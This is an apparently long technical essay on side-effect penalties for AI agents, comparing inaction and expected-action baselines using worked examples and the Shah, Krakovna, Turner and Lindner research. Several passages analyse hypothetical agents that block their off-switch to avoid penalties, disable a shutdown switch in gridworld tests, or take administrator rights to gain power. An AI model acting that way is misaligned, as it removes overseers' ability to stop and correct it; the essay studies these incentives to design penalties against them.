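These effects are much smaller than we would expect from the temporal-difference error alone. If utility equals dollars, a 94% chance of winning $56.70 leaves an error of only 3.40 when the pointer stops, while a 9% chance leaves 51.60. The second error is about fifteen times larger, but the ratings differed by less than a third. The scale's upper limit of 50 may have slightly reduced the difference. Participants may also still have been enjoying the appearance of a promising gamble a few seconds before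 the pointer stopped.

The formula that Mellers and colleagues fitted to the ratings has room for an outcome that people expected and still feel. Up to a rescaling, the feeling about outcome a, when b was the alternative, is

u_a + (1 − s_a) · g(u_a − u_b)

where u_a and u_b are the utilities of the two outcomes, s_a is the believed probability of a, and g is how strongly people feel the comparison. If g leaves the difference unchanged, the second term is exactly the temporal-difference error. For the deleted file it gives 0.99 × (0 − 100) = −99. The first term doesn't depend on expectations at all. The formula left less than 1% of the variation in the average ratings unexplained, although it had 20 adjustable numbers to fit 100 averages.

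Participants also rated outcomes against a baseline of their own, the result they could have had instead. Winning nothing pleased those who had just avoided a loss of $56.70 and disappointed those who had just missed a win of that size. Getting the worse outcome had a larger effect than getting the better one, with estimates of 41 and 29 in the second experiment's two-outcome gambles. A user with perfectly accurate predictions may therefore still feel worse off on average, even though the corrections to her expectations average zero.

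*A link between age, affect, and predictions?* summarises later work that found the same direction of effect. In gambling experiments by Rutledge and colleagues, people's reported happiness rose after rewards that were better than predicted and fell after worse ones. The paper warns against extending this to every kind of surprise. In perceptual tasks, where no reward depends on the answer, studies link good feeling to predicting correctly.

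### Whose impact is it?

Felt impact includes everything that happened since the person last took stock, whoever caused it. Separating out the agent's share still takes a baseline.

Suppose a passenger on a crowded bus expects her day to be worth 100 to her. One stranger treads on her foot, which lowers that value by 2, and another steals her wallet, which lowers it by 40. Her expectation falls to 58, but the total drop of 42 doesn't separate the two strangers' effects. The thief's share is the difference in value between what happened and a world where he does nothing and the other stranger still treads on her foot. Her day would be worth 98 in that world, so the thief accounts for 40. The same comparison for the other stranger gives 2.

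The shares hardly change if the baseline is what she expected each stranger to do, rather than inaction. Strangers on a bus normally leave each other alone, so she expected both to stand there quietly, which for her purposes is the same as doing nothing. The second stranger's share would be 39.6 if she had thought there was a 1% chance that he would rob her, and exactly 40 if she had thought it impossible.

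### Surroundings that already suit people

The argument so far explains why people feel unexpected harm most, but not why unexpected changes should be harmful rather than pleasant. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues give a reason in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). By the time a robot starts work, people have usually arranged the place to suit themselves. If 19 of the 20 things in a room are as the owner likes them, changing one of the 20 at random will be for the worse 19 times out of 20. Shah and colleagues think this is why inaction appeals to people as a baseline.

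Their argument concerns what is good or bad for people, but it extends easily to what people expect. An owner who has kept a vase whole for years has good reason to predict that it will be whole tomorrow. Her effort to keep it whole is also evidence that she wants it whole. A robot that breaks the vase therefore does something she had reason not to expect and probably did not want.

Shah and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm that infers preferences from a single look at a room. Its user, Alice, has unknown weights θ on features such as broken vases. The algorithm considers every history τ that could have led to the room's present state s₀, and looks for the weights that make that state most likely:

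p(s₀ | θ) = Σ_τ p(τ | θ)

The algorithm assumes that Alice usually, but not always, took the actions that served her best. If she were indifferent to vases, she would probably have walked through this one by now. Since it is intact, the algorithm infers that she dislikes broken vases, and the robot adds the inferred reward to the reward for its task. When the researchers set the algorithm to assume that Alice had lived there longer than she really had, it still learned what the robot shouldn't do, because a vase that stays intact for longer is stronger evidence that she cared.

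In their small grid worlds, the robot went around the vase, and so did robots with ordinary impact penalties. The methods behaved differently when the world contained a toy train running on a track. A penalty for any change from the starting state led the robot to break the train immediately to keep it in place, another case of interference. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline avoided this, but it failed when the train needed a new battery to keep running and the robot's task reward didn't mention the train, because the penalty counted using up a battery as a side effect. Their algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, since one battery was gone and the train was running, and the robot delivered the next battery.

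The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase was intact only because she had never gone near it, so its condition gave no evidence of her wishes, and the robot broke it. When the algorithm wasn't given Alice's starting position, it included routes that would have taken her past the vase, and the robot avoided it. Shah and colleagues also mention the oxygen in the air, which suits people although nobody arranged it. Losing it would be unexpected and terrible, but the algorithm wouldn't infer that people want to keep it. The test worlds were tiny, with features chosen by hand and physics given to the robot in advance. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues replaced those features and physics with learned models, and their program could reproduce a simulated body's skill from a single state.

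The argument is weakest when applied to the task itself. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, describe chores as ways people want their house to differ from how it is. A messy room isn't in the state its owner wants, and she expects the robot to change it.

### When the two criteria agree

Surprise is a good sign of damage if the user has accurate expectations about what the agent will do and what will follow. If she thinks deletion has a 1% chance and the real rate is 10%, her average felt impact is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−99) = −9. *Neurocognitive biases from the lab to real life* (Vandendriessche and Palminteri, 2023) discusses a study by Villano and colleagues in which students were more likely to revise their grade expectations after good surprises than after bad ones. People who learn this way may stay too optimistic.

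A harmful action surprises an accurate user only if that user expected no damage. A user who correctly puts the chance that a file will be deleted at 99% will hardly be surprised by the deletion, even though the file is lost.

Finally, the effects have to fall on things she cares about. As Turner points out in *Deducing Impact* (2019), a traffic jam is a big deal to commuters who are running late and to hardly anyone else. If a delivery robot blocks a road, its owner may be surprised to hear of it but still feel no impact, as long as her parcel arrives.

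## Can the expected action replace inaction as the baseline?

In May 2020, Rohin Shah, the first author of *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, suggested measuring an agent's impact against what people had expected it to do. He was replying to Victoria Krakovna in the online comments on *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode featuring him and Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher. Shah and Krakovna were arguing about Turner's theory of felt impact, and his suggestion was narrower than a proposal for a new penalty.

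### How the proposal arose

Shah began by doubting that it made sense to penalize felt impact. If a person's beliefs are accurate, the corrections to her expectations average zero, and someone who knew everything in advance would never feel an impact.

Krakovna replied that this result came from his choice of baseline. Turner's idea, a change in how well people can get what they want, leaves open what to compare the present with and whether gains may cancel losses. Shah had compared a person's prospects with her prospects a moment earlier, and had let gains and losses cancel. Krakovna offered a different version:

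impact(s, a) = |E[V(s, a)] − E[V(s, no-op)]|

V(s, a) is how well the person's wants are served if the agent takes action a in state s, and V(s, no-op) is the same quantity if the agent does nothing at that step. The difference between the two doesn't vanish when the person knows what the agent will do. A passenger who knows that a thief will take her wallet is still worse off than if he had done nothing.

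Turner agreed with Shah's reading of the theory, but added that it only describes when people feel an impact, not how to build an agent that has little impact. Krakovna then distinguished everything that happens to a person from the part that one agent causes, using the example of the passenger on the crowded bus. She argued that a penalty should count only the agent's part, and that the stepwise inaction baseline is the natural comparison for measuring it.

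Shah answered that if any baseline is natural for the agent's share, it is "what the human expected the agent to do". This baseline agrees with inaction on the bus, where passengers expect strangers to leave them alone, but not on the road. Stepwise inaction measures other drivers' impact on a commuter by comparing their driving with what would happen if they all fell unconscious at the wheel. That would cause many crashes and a huge traffic jam, so by this measure the other drivers have an enormous impact on her simply by continuing to drive. Measured against what she expected, their normal driving has almost no impact, while a driver who passes out and causes a crash has a large one. This is surely closer to how people talk about traffic.

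Krakovna accepted that stepwise inaction has problems, but she defended a baseline of inaction from the start. Under that baseline, the driver never leaves the garage, and nobody crashes. She added that the expected action is itself a counterfactual, since someone has to work out how the world would have unfolded if the agent had taken it. Using the expected action also requires a lot of information from the person, who may have no single expectation to report.

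Shah asked where the start should be. A reinforcement learning program has a definite start because it trains in separate runs called episodes, but a person's life among other drivers doesn't. If the baseline assumes that the other drivers never left their garages, its roads are always empty. The commuter would then feel the other drivers' impact all day because they keep her from driving at 120 miles per hour, which seemed wrong to Shah.

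The empty roads appear only if the comparison removes all the drivers at once. Removing one driver barely changes the commuter's journey. A designer might still need the joint comparison, since a company may run the same software in ten thousand taxis, and a city could have noticeably less congestion without them. The commuter, who is used to the taxis, wouldn't call the added congestion an impact, but a designer might reasonably want to penalize it.

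Shah's claim allows for this, because he was only predicting what people would describe as impactful. He had no strong opinion about which baseline would work best in a penalty meant to prevent catastrophes, although he thought the driving example counted against stepwise inaction there as well. He agreed with Krakovna that there was no clear way to write his baseline in code, and she was happy to treat it as a source of intuition about what feels impactful. He also decided to give intuitions from Turner's essays less weight, because the essays take the position of someone to whom things happen, whereas a penalty concerns what an AI system does to others.

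So neither of them proposed the expected action as the baseline for a penalty. Whether it would work as one depends on how well it performs in the cases where the inaction baseline causes problems.

### Fixed and updated expectations

Like inaction, the user's expectation can serve as a baseline in two ways. A designer could record how the user expects the agent to behave before it starts. The baseline at any later time is then the world in which the agent had behaved that way throughout. Or the designer could update the expectation at each step. The user, who has seen everything so far, predicts the next action, and the baseline is the world in which the agent takes that action instead of its actual one.

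A fixed expectation has to be a rule, which reinforcement learning calls a policy, rather than a list of actions. A passenger can predict at the start of a trip that the car will stop at red lights, but not when each light will change. A car that followed a list would drive through any light that happened to turn red.

The table compares four baselines on five cases. It assumes the user expects the agent to do its task competently and considerately, and that the deviation measure includes later consequences. A baseline passes if the penalty gives the agent no reason to behave badly and doesn't treat good behaviour as a large impact. "Tested" means Krakovna and colleagues ran the experiment, "argued" means somebody published the reasoning, and "deduced" means the verdict follows from the definitions but hasn't been tested experimentally.

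| Case | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction | Expectation fixed at the start | Expectation updated each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | Passes from the garage, fails from a moving car (argued) | Fails (argued) | Passes (argued) | Passes (argued) |
| Sushi on the belt | Passes (tested) | Passes (tested) | Passes (deduced) | Passes (deduced) |
| Vase on the belt | Fails with a one-time reward (tested) | Passes (tested) | Passes (deduced) | Passes (deduced) |
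| Open door | Passes (argued) | Fails (argued) | Passes (deduced) | Passes if the user expects the agent to close it (deduced) |
| Red light | Passes (argued) | Fails (argued) | Passes (deduced) | Passes, with a single penalty for failing to stop (deduced) |

Shah didn't distinguish the two kinds of expectation, so his argument covers both. Lindner and colleagues make the same objection to stepwise inaction, because a car on a highway will probably crash if its controller does nothing. They add that inaction from the start is no safer if the agent takes over from a human driver in a moving car; Krakovna's answer about the garage doesn't help in that case.

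**Sushi on the belt.** With either kind of inaction as the baseline, the customer still eats the sushi, so the agent has no reason to interfere. Using the expected action as the baseline gives the same result if the user expects the agent to walk to its square and leave the sushi alone.

In the earlier toy calculation of the vase on the belt, an agent that keeps the vase safe scores 0.5 with inaction from the start as the baseline and 0.9 with stepwise inaction. An agent that puts it back to break scores 1.0 and 0.8, respectively. With the expected action as the baseline, keeping the vase safe carries no penalty and scores 1.0, because a user who asked for the rescue expects the vase to stay off the belt. Putting it back scores 0.5 under a fixed expectation, because the vase then differs from the baseline for five steps, and 0.9 under an updated one, which penalizes the agent once. Both expectations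 favor keeping the vase safe, by 0.5 when fixed and by 0.1 when updated, which is the same margin as under stepwise inaction.

### The open door and the red light

Krakovna and colleagues devised the door case for their 2020 paper to show a flaw in the stepwise inaction baseline. An agent must open the front door of the house to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Even with a rollout, stepwise inaction penalizes the agent for the vase only once, when it opens the door, so the agent has no reason to go back and close it.

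An example with invented numbers illustrates how the four baselines differ. Suppose reaching the store earns a reward of 1, the time spent closing the door subtracts 0.02 from the reward, and λ is 0.1. The measure counts vases that are broken in the actual world but whole in the baseline, and ten steps remain after the vase breaks.

| Baseline | Score if the agent leaves the door open | Score if it closes the door |
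|---|---|---|
| Inaction from the start | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Fixed expectation that it will close the door | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Updated expectation that it will close the door | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Either expectation, if the user thinks it will leave the door open | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The updated expectation works here because the user's prediction includes a repair, which an inaction baseline never does. After seeing the agent open the door, she expects the agent to close it, so walking away departs from the baseline. But the incentive to close the door is weaker than under a fixed expectation. If closing the door lowered the agent's score by 0.15, the agent would score 0.85 for closing it and 0.90 for leaving it open under the updated expectation, so it would leave it open. Under the fixed expectation, it would still close the door.

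The result in the last row is worse than any that an inaction baseline produces. If the user expects the agent to leave the door open, the baseline includes the broken vase from the start, so the agent receives no penalty for it, whereas stepwise inaction at least penalizes the agent once.

Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), described the red light example in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. An agent has to drive a car down a straight road, and once the car has accelerated, it keeps its speed unless the agent intervenes. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. With stepwise inaction as the baseline, the agent receives the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so it carries no further penalty, and the agent would probably be penalized again for stopping.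 If the baseline is inaction from the start, the collision is compared with a world in which the car never moved and the pedestrian is unhurt, so the agent has a reason to brake.

Stuart Armstrong, who had proposed an early impact measure with Levinstein, commented that the case showed that the measure must account for what things mean, because a pedestrian's death is bad while a pigeon flying off the road is fine. Krakovna disagreed about what the example showed. She wanted the baseline to give the agent a reason to undo any delayed effect, large or small, and wanted the pedestrian's death to be weighted more heavily than the pigeon's flight in the deviation measure.

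When a passenger expects the car to obey traffic lights, the car stops in the baseline. If the look-ahead assumes that the car will behave as she expects from the next moment on, the car is penalized when it passes the last point at which braking could save the pedestrian.

### When harm becomes expected

After that point, the updated expectation has the same weakness as stepwise inaction. A passenger who sees that the car can no longer stop now expects the collision, and a user who has watched a robot drop a vase from a high balcony expects the vase to break.

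Without a look-ahead, an updated expectation never penalizes the robot for dropping the vase, because by the time the vase lands, the user already expects it to be broken. A look-ahead penalizes the drop, but only once, so the robot would gain nothing by catching the vase, even if it still could. If the measure counts changes in both directions, a catch that the user didn't expect would add a second penalty.

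A fixed expectation avoids this because it still refers to the world in which the robot held on to the vase. A broken vase would count against the robot at every later step, so the robot does better by catching it. Measuring inaction from the beginning has the same effect.

The fixed version can do worse when a user tries to switch the robot off. Suppose a robot does something alarming at ten o'clock and its user reaches for the off-switch. She had expected good behaviour until noon, so in the fixed baseline the robot did nothing alarming and is still running. Under attainable utility, a robot that lets her switch it off loses nearly everything it could have achieved and receives a large penalty for the next two hours. It can avoid the penalty by blocking the switch. An updated expectation handles this better, because a user who has just pressed the switch expects the robot to stop. Turner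 raised a similar objection to another baseline in the comments on Vika's post. If the agent compares its future with its present state, in which it is running and could avoid a shutdown, allowing a shutdown counts as a big loss.

For tasks with occasional rewards, Krakovna suggested a hybrid inaction baseline that restarts from the current state each time the agent earns a reward. After the agent rescues a vase, the baseline would include the rescued vase, so the agent would have no reason to undo the rescue. She kept inaction rollouts at each restart so that the penalty would still cover delayed effects. A designer could renew an expectation in the same way, for example each time the user accepts a finished piece of work. The agent would still be accountable for a door it left open during the current job, but not for completed jobs. Damage that the user failed to notice before accepting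 the work would also enter the baseline.

### What a baseline should leave out

The last row of the door table raises the question of what a baseline is for. Krakovna and colleagues describe theirs as what happens by default, which need not be safe or useful. The baseline is meant to remove from the penalty any bad things that may happen by default, since the agent doesn't cause them. Without the baseline, the agent would have a reason to interfere with the customer's sushi.

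One reader of the July post, adamShimi, asked whether the baseline shouldn't also include some judgment of the default, since the default is sometimes fine and sometimes means that a pedestrian dies. Krakovna replied that the baseline is "not intended to indicate what should happen, but rather what happens by ...". Specifying what should happen usually takes human input about each environment, which impact measures generally try to avoid. adamShimi objected that a default in which the agent kills someone by doing nothing feels different from one in which its inaction kills nobody. Krakovna thought the word "killing" caused part of that feeling. If nobody had deployed the agent and someone died in the meantime, the death would not be part of the agent's impact.

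Lindner and colleagues take the opposite view, that the baseline should represent a safe policy. If an agent driving a moving car lets go of the wheel, the default is a crash, which Krakovna's definition does not count as a side effect. Most people would blame the agent for the crash, because it had taken over the driving. Her account seems right for a cleaning robot that leaves other people's accidents alone, but much less convincing when people depend on the agent to keep something going.

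An expected-action baseline leaves out more than either of these views allows for. The difference between what happened and what would have happened under inaction has two parts:

(actual − inaction) = (expected − inaction) + (actual − expected)

An inaction baseline counts the full effect of an action, while an expected-action baseline counts only how far that effect differs from the expected action's. If a car burns 5.5 litres of fuel on a trip and its owner expected 5, its impact is 5.5 litres relative to inaction and 0.5 relative to the expected action. Both baselines remove the effects of the weather and other people, since those are present on both sides of the comparison. The expected-action baseline also removes the 5 litres the owner expected, even though the car burned them.

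The human input that Krakovna wanted to avoid is harder to avoid than the exchange suggests. On AXRP (2021), she accepted that a useful impact measure must reflect some human values, and mentioned Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Whether that matters depends on how people feel about the water. But she would put this information in the deviation measure, as weights on different states or goals, and she thought an agent might learn much of it by observing how people have arranged the world. Those weights can stay the same whether or not anyone expects the robot to spill the water, whereas if the information goes into the baseline as a prediction, the penalty for the spill falls as the spill becomes more likely.

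### Other policies as the baseline

The 2020 method can use a baseline other than inaction. Krakovna and colleagues define the baseline policy as any default course of action, such as doing nothing, and leave the choice of policy to later work. A designer could use the policy that the user expects as the baseline.

Their agent earns an extra reward for being able to carry out possible future tasks. To calculate it, the algorithm runs the baseline policy from the start for as many steps as the agent has taken. It then imagines two agents pursuing the same future goal, one from the actual state and one from the baseline state, and gives the reward only when both have arrived. In a deterministic world, the value of future task i is

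V_i = min(γⁿ, γᵐ)

where n is the number of steps to the goal from the actual state and m is the number from the baseline state. The minimum can never exceed γᵐ, and an agent that follows the baseline policy always gets exactly γᵐ. No other policy can do better on this reward alone, so the agent has no incentive to interfere. This is the core of their proof, and it works for any baseline policy.

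With an expected policy, however, the proof guarantees less than it appears to. Suppose a future task is to put flowers in a vase, which takes five steps if the vase is whole. With γ at 0.99, the task is then worth about 0.95. If the user expects the agent to break the vase, the task is impossible from the baseline state, so it is worth min(0.95, 0) = 0 even if the agent keeps the vase safe. The same happens on the sushi belt if the user expects the robot to clear away every plate. Interference is defined as a departure from the baseline, and the robot takes the customer's meal in the baseline, so taking it no longer counts as interference.

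The baseline policy in the paper is also independent of the task, whereas a user who has given the agent a job expects it to do that job. In the belt calculation, an agent that never lifts the vase scores 0 under inaction from the start and −0.5 under a fixed expectation. If the designer sets the penalty λ too high, the agent does nothing when the baseline is inaction, but imitates the user's prediction when the baseline is the expected action. Imitation is convenient if the prediction is a good one. But Armstrong and Levinstein's procedure of starting with a huge penalty and lowering it cautiously relies on the agent being idle at first, and here it would be active from the beginning.

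In the comments on Vika's post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy that represents what normally happens, and using it at each step in place of inaction. This version needs no predictions from the user. For a car, the policy might be a simple program that stays in its lane, keeps its distance and brakes for obstacles. The agent could improve on the simple policy, but would be penalized for changing what it could achieve by much more or less than the simple policy would. A designer could check how such a program behaves in a simulator, which is harder to do with a passenger's expectations. Lindner and colleagues consider a similar idea, a policy that experts know to be safe, and warn that building one takes time and isn't always possible. They regard safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem.

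Some of the trouble with driving may come from the rollout rather than the baseline, as Turner thought. Lindner and colleagues criticize inaction rollouts with the example of an agent that jumps. The rollout assumes the agent does nothing after jumping, so the forecast can't include a proper landing. If a driver lets go of the wheel for a tenth of a second and then drives normally, the car ends up almost exactly where it would have been. So if the rollouts assume normal driving, even stepwise inaction gives ordinary driving a very small impact.

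The penalty depends on the choice of rollout policy, though. Lindner and colleagues suggest the agent's own current policy as one possibility. If that policy is to walk through a vase, an agent that pauses for one step will break the vase one step later, so the forecasts for pausing and for breaking it now are nearly the same and the penalty almost disappears. With a separate rollout policy that walks around vases, the forecast after a pause has the vase intact, so the agent receives the full penalty for breaking it.

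### Small differences that grow

In a chaotic environment, tiny disturbances grow into large differences. A robot that crosses a room moves the air, and a detailed enough simulation might show different weather a month later. Lindner and colleagues point out that both inaction baselines would penalize nearly everything the agent does in such an environment. If the designer lowers λ enough for the agent to act, the penalty may become too weak to prevent real damage.

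Suppose a simulator tracks 1,000 details of next month's weather, and any movement by the robot changes 500 of them. Walking around a vase changes 500 details, and walking through it changes 501. If crossing the room is worth 1, the robot will move only if the penalty weight λ is below 1/500, or 0.002. Breaking the vase then adds less than 0.002 to the penalty, and a shortcut that saves a second could easily be worth more than that.

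The problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting, but Lindner and colleagues don't want to limit that ability, since the agent needs it to avoid side effects. Describing the world in broader terms, as Armstrong and Levinstein recommend, helps only partly, because weather is already a broad feature and an advanced system might replace the designer's description with a finer one of its own.

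Lindner and colleagues distinguish typical actions like moving, which serve many different tasks, from atypical ones like firing a weapon. A strong penalty on moving makes the agent useless, while a strong penalty on firing weapons interferes with very few tasks.

The designer can use people's expectations to make a similar distinction without any simulation. A user expects the robot to cross the room, but doesn't expect it to take any particular one of thousands of slightly different paths. If the designer compares the robot's action with the nearest action the user expects, every such path is its own nearest expected action, and the penalty is zero however the path affects the weather. If the designer instead chose one path to stand for all of them, the robot's actual path would differ from it by a few centimetres, and the 500 changed details would return. A fixed expectation is especially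 vulnerable to this problem because the expected and actual worlds have the whole episode to diverge.

However, expected actions are not quite the same as typical actions. Moving is typical, but nobody expects a cleaning robot to move around the neighbour's garden. The owner of an armed security robot may expect it to fire, though firing is not typical because it serves few other tasks.

Because expectations are coarse, the deviation measure has to be coarse as well. If the simulator still tracks the weather, any action outside the expected set differs from the nearest expected one in about 500 weather details. Sorting forty books by colour might then score around 500 and throwing them away around 540, so the penalty would be little more than a penalty on surprise.

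The other difficulty arises when an agent predicts much better than its user. Lindner and colleagues note that people don't care if a robot's movements alter the weather slightly, but would care if they caused a hurricane. Suppose the robot could foresee that one path across the room would lead to a hurricane. The user expects the robot to cross the room and finds that path no more surprising than any other, so the penalty is zero. If the robot had something to gain from the hurricane, it could choose that path in order to cause it.

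Comparing probabilities might catch this. Lindner and colleagues propose comparing p(s|A), the probability of a later state given the agent's actions, with p(s|B), its probability given the baseline's actions, both averaged over every disturbance the agent didn't cause. If B is the user's expectation, spread over all the paths she thinks possible, a path chosen for convenience barely changes the probability of a hurricane, but a path chosen because the robot can foresee a hurricane raises it, provided the calculation uses everything the robot knows. As far as Lindner and colleagues knew in 2021, nobody had turned this comparison into a working penalty.

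## When does an expected action have a large impact?

A demolition robot that destroys the right house on schedule does what the people who hired it expect. An expected-action baseline gives no penalty, however large the impact, because the actual and expected outcomes match. Sometimes a designer wants this. But a user may also expect an action because she has got used to damage, doesn't consider who else the action hurts, or has agreed to let the agent become more powerful.

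### A large task the user asked for

Suppose demolishing the house changes 100 of the features that the deviation measure counts, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for the job. The robot can enter through the gate, or it can save time by driving over the neighbour's fence, which changes one more feature. If the baseline is inaction, the penalty for the demolition is 100λ, so the job is worth doing only if λ is below 0.01. Flattening the fence then adds less than 0.01 to the penalty, so the robot will do it for any shortcut worth at least 1% of the job's reward. If the baseline is the expected action, the demolition carries no penalty. The designer can therefore set λ to 1, which makes the penalty for flattening the fence equal to the reward for the job.

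The dilemma in setting the penalty weight λ is that a penalty strong enough to stop the damage may also stop the requested task, because an inaction baseline penalizes both at the same rate. Turner and colleagues say that λ loosely expresses how wrong the designer thinks the specified reward might be. On the building site, the designer is sure about the house but unsure about everything around it, and a single value of λ can't represent both levels of confidence.

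Rewarding the finished state, which was Krakovna and colleagues' answer to offsetting, doesn't help here. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step on which the site is clear. It can earn 50 by using the gate, or 51 by driving over the fence and finishing a step sooner. With stepwise inaction, which counts each change once, the gate route scores 50 − 100λ and the fence route scores 51 − 101λ. The gate route scores higher only if λ is above 1, but then both scores are negative and the robot doesn't do the job. So whenever λ is low enough for the robot to do the job, it flattens the fence.

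This is one reason Lindner and colleagues don't want to rely on rewarding finished states. They suggest separating the task from its surroundings with a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. The consequences of the task are the effects of the goal state in the graph. More light in the neighbour's kitchen is an effect of the cleared site, while the broken fence is an effect of the route. A designer with this graph could exempt the first and penalize the second without asking what the user predicts. But someone has to supply the graph, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a distinct goal.

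### Damage the user has come to expect

The owner of a clumsy dishwashing robot may think it 90% likely that the robot will chip a cup tonight. A measure with an inaction baseline counts a chipped cup as one unit of damage, whatever she expects. If the baseline is instead the average of the outcomes she considers possible, weighted by their probability, it contains 0.9 of a chipped cup. Chipping a cup then differs from the baseline by 0.1, and washing up without an accident differs by 0.9. A measure that counts both gains and losses would therefore penalize careful washing nine times as heavily as chipping a cup. A measure that counts only losses would not penalize careful washing, but its penalty for a chipped cup would still be only 0.1.

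The chemical plant that Lindner and colleagues imagined has a different problem. Suppose, for illustration, that reaction A releases 10 tonnes of harmless waste, reaction B releases 1 tonne of poison, and each makes product worth 20. Under inaction the plant releases nothing. If the penalty is λ times the mass of waste, A scores 20 − 10λ, B scores 20 − λ, and inaction scores 0. The controller prefers B for every positive λ up to 20 and shuts the plant above that, so no positive λ makes it prefer A.

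An expected-action baseline also selects B if the operator expects B. If she expects A, choosing B incurs a penalty of 9λ, because B releases nine tonnes less than she expected. The penalty leads the controller to choose A, which is better, but only by accident, because a third reaction that released 10 tonnes of poison would match A's tonnage and incur no penalty.

Neither criterion contains a value judgement, so the designer has to add one. For example, the deviation measure could count harm instead of mass, at 0.1 per tonne of harmless waste and 100 per tonne of poison.

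| Measure and baseline | Deviation for A | Deviation for B | Reaction favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, inaction | 10 | 1 | B |
| Mass, operator expects A | 0 | 9 | A |
| Mass, operator expects B | 9 | 0 | B |
| Harm, inaction | 1 | 100 | A |
| Harm, operator expects A | 0 | 99 | A |
| Harm, operator expects B | 99 | 0 | B |

The weights fix the inaction baseline but not the expected-action baseline. When the operator expects poison, the cleaner reaction counts as a large departure. If the measure counts only extra harm, both reactions score 0 in the last row, so a slightly higher output would be enough to favor B.

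A designer could instead make the measure reward the agent for reducing harm as much as it penalizes the agent for causing harm. Reaction A then beats B by 99λ under either baseline, because subtracting the same baseline from both options doesn't change the difference between them. The comparison now depends entirely on the weights. Lindner and colleagues warn that designers can get these weights wrong, just as they can get the original reward wrong, and they regard choosing the weights as an open problem.

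### Harm to people the user leaves out

During a drought, a farmer tells an irrigation agent to keep his fields wet. The agent takes most of the water from a stream, and the wells in a village downstream run dry. The farmer knew this would happen, so an expected-action baseline gives no penalty.

An inaction baseline compares the dry wells with full ones, but the agent is penalized for the difference only if the deviation measure covers the wells. Attainable utility may not cover them, since it tracks what the agent itself could achieve. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) acknowledge in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that an agent may have distant effects that don't show up in its auxiliary values. If all the irrigation agent's auxiliary goals concern the farm, it could drain the village's wells and still be able to achieve those goals as easily as before.

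The designer could fix this by adding goals that involve the wells, but that wouldn't be enough with an expected-action baseline, because the farmer's prediction already includes dry wells. The designer would also have to use the villagers' predictions, and penalize the agent for the largest departure from any affected person's prediction. This would work in the first dry summer, when the villagers still expect water. After several dry summers they would expect dry wells, and the penalty would disappear even though they still had no water.

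### Power the user expects the agent to take

Suppose a company gives an agent administrator rights over its servers and expects the agent to use them. The agent can achieve an average of 10 across its auxiliary goals without the rights and 30 with them. If an impact measure counts gains as well as losses and uses an inaction baseline, taking the rights scores a deviation of 20. With an expected-action baseline, taking them scores 0 and declining them scores 20, so the agent has a reason to take the rights whether or not its task requires them.

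Turner cares most about the impact an agent has by gaining power. Money, computing power and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so even an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to seek them, possibly at people's expense. If the agent gains nothing by becoming more powerful, it loses much of its motive to harm anyone, without anyone having to specify what people value. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he investigated whether people could build capable agents that have limited impact and don't seek power, even without fully solving how to align them with human interests.

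How well this works depends partly on whether power can be measured without knowing the agent's goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) found some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but concluded that the claim might have limited use for prediction, because one can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something substantial about what it wants. For example, whether a larger budget or access to more computers would give an agent more power may depend on its goals. Attainable utility always produces a ranking, but that ranking depends partly on the designer's choice of auxiliary goals.

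An expected action can also have a large impact by removing options. Turner and colleagues describe reward design as a repeated game in which designers specify a reward, watch what the agent does, and correct the reward. A correction is useful only if the agent can still do what the corrected reward requires, and it can't if it has already wrecked the factory's equipment. The agent should therefore preserve its ability to pursue the right goal even before anyone has specified it. If a user fully expects an agent to delete the company's backups, a penalty measured against the expected action doesn't discourage the deletion, while a penalty measured against inaction includes the lost options.

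### What penalties achieved without a model of the user

In experiments from 2019 and 2020, Turner and colleagues tested whether an agent could avoid damage without knowing anything about users' wishes or predictions. In four of their five small gridworlds, the agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal square, and in the fifth, for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. A hidden score subtracted 2 points if the agent caused a particular side effect, such as wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting the rescued vase back on the belt, or stopping a pallet that was moving towards a person.

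Turner and colleagues drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random for the penalty, each of which assigned an arbitrary value to every state. The agent spent 4,000 episodes exploring at random and 2,000 more learning the task. An agent with no penalty wedged the crate, hit the person and disabled the switch. An agent avoided all five side effects when it had the stepwise baseline, a measure that counted both gains and losses, and a perfect model for looking nine steps ahead. In the crate world, as few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough. Turner and colleagues think this is because an agent's abilities to achieve most goals rise and fall together, so protecting a few arbitrary ones also protects the one the designer cares about.

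The off-switch test shows why the agent needed to look ahead. The agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables the switch. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250, and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249. A penalty that compares disabling the switch with waiting one step therefore counts a difference of only 1, which is why the version without a model failed this test at ordinary settings. Compared with a future in which the agent keeps waiting and shuts down, the difference is about 250.

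In the same experiments, the dilemma over λ had an exact threshold. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve none of its auxiliary goals. With Turner and colleagues' normalization, the penalty for finishing was exactly λ, so the agent's reward for finishing was 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never went to the goal.

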